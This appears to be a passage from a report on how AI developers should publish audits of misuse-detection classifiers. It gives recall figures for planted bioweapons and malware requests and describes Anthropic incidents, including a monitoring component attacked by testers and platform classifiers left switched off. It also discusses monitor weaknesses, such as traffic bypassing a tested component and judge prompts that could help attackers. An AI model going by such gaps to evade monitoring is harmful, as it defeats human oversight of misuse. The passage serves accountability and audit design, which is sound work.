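| Judge | Model version, full prompt and date, with the number of verdicts that people checked |
| Harmful conversations found | 200 high, 8 middle, 0 low |
| Estimated recall | 84%, and at least 44% with 95% confidence |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% |
| Planted bioweapons requests caught | 47 of 50 (94%, plausible range 83–99%) |
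| Planted malware requests caught | 41 of 50 (82%, plausible range 69–91%) |

A developer who published only the 84% would omit that the sample can't rule out a recall of 44%. The planted cases add figures for each group, but those figures depend on the disguises the testers chose and shouldn't go into the estimate for real traffic. The judge's prompt matters as much as its version, since a small change in a policy's wording can change the judge's verdict on many borderline cases. Publishing the prompt could help attackers, so a developer might show it only to the outside auditor and publish the dates of any changes.

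The entry for traffic covered is easy to neglect. After Anthropic reported its first three incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote to ask which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether these were the only incidents. Those are the right questions to ask about any audit that reports a count. Anthropic's answer about whether there were other incidents changed when it found the fourth.

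Readers also need to know which parts of a system an audit tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) originally implied that testers had attacked a whole monitoring system. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the text to say that the testers had attacked one key component. A component that resists attack offers little protection if traffic can bypass it.

Published audits also need correcting when someone later finds a gap. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the human feedback platforms. After discovering that the classifiers on those platforms had been off, the company raised the rating to low and wrote that other, similar problems had become more likely.
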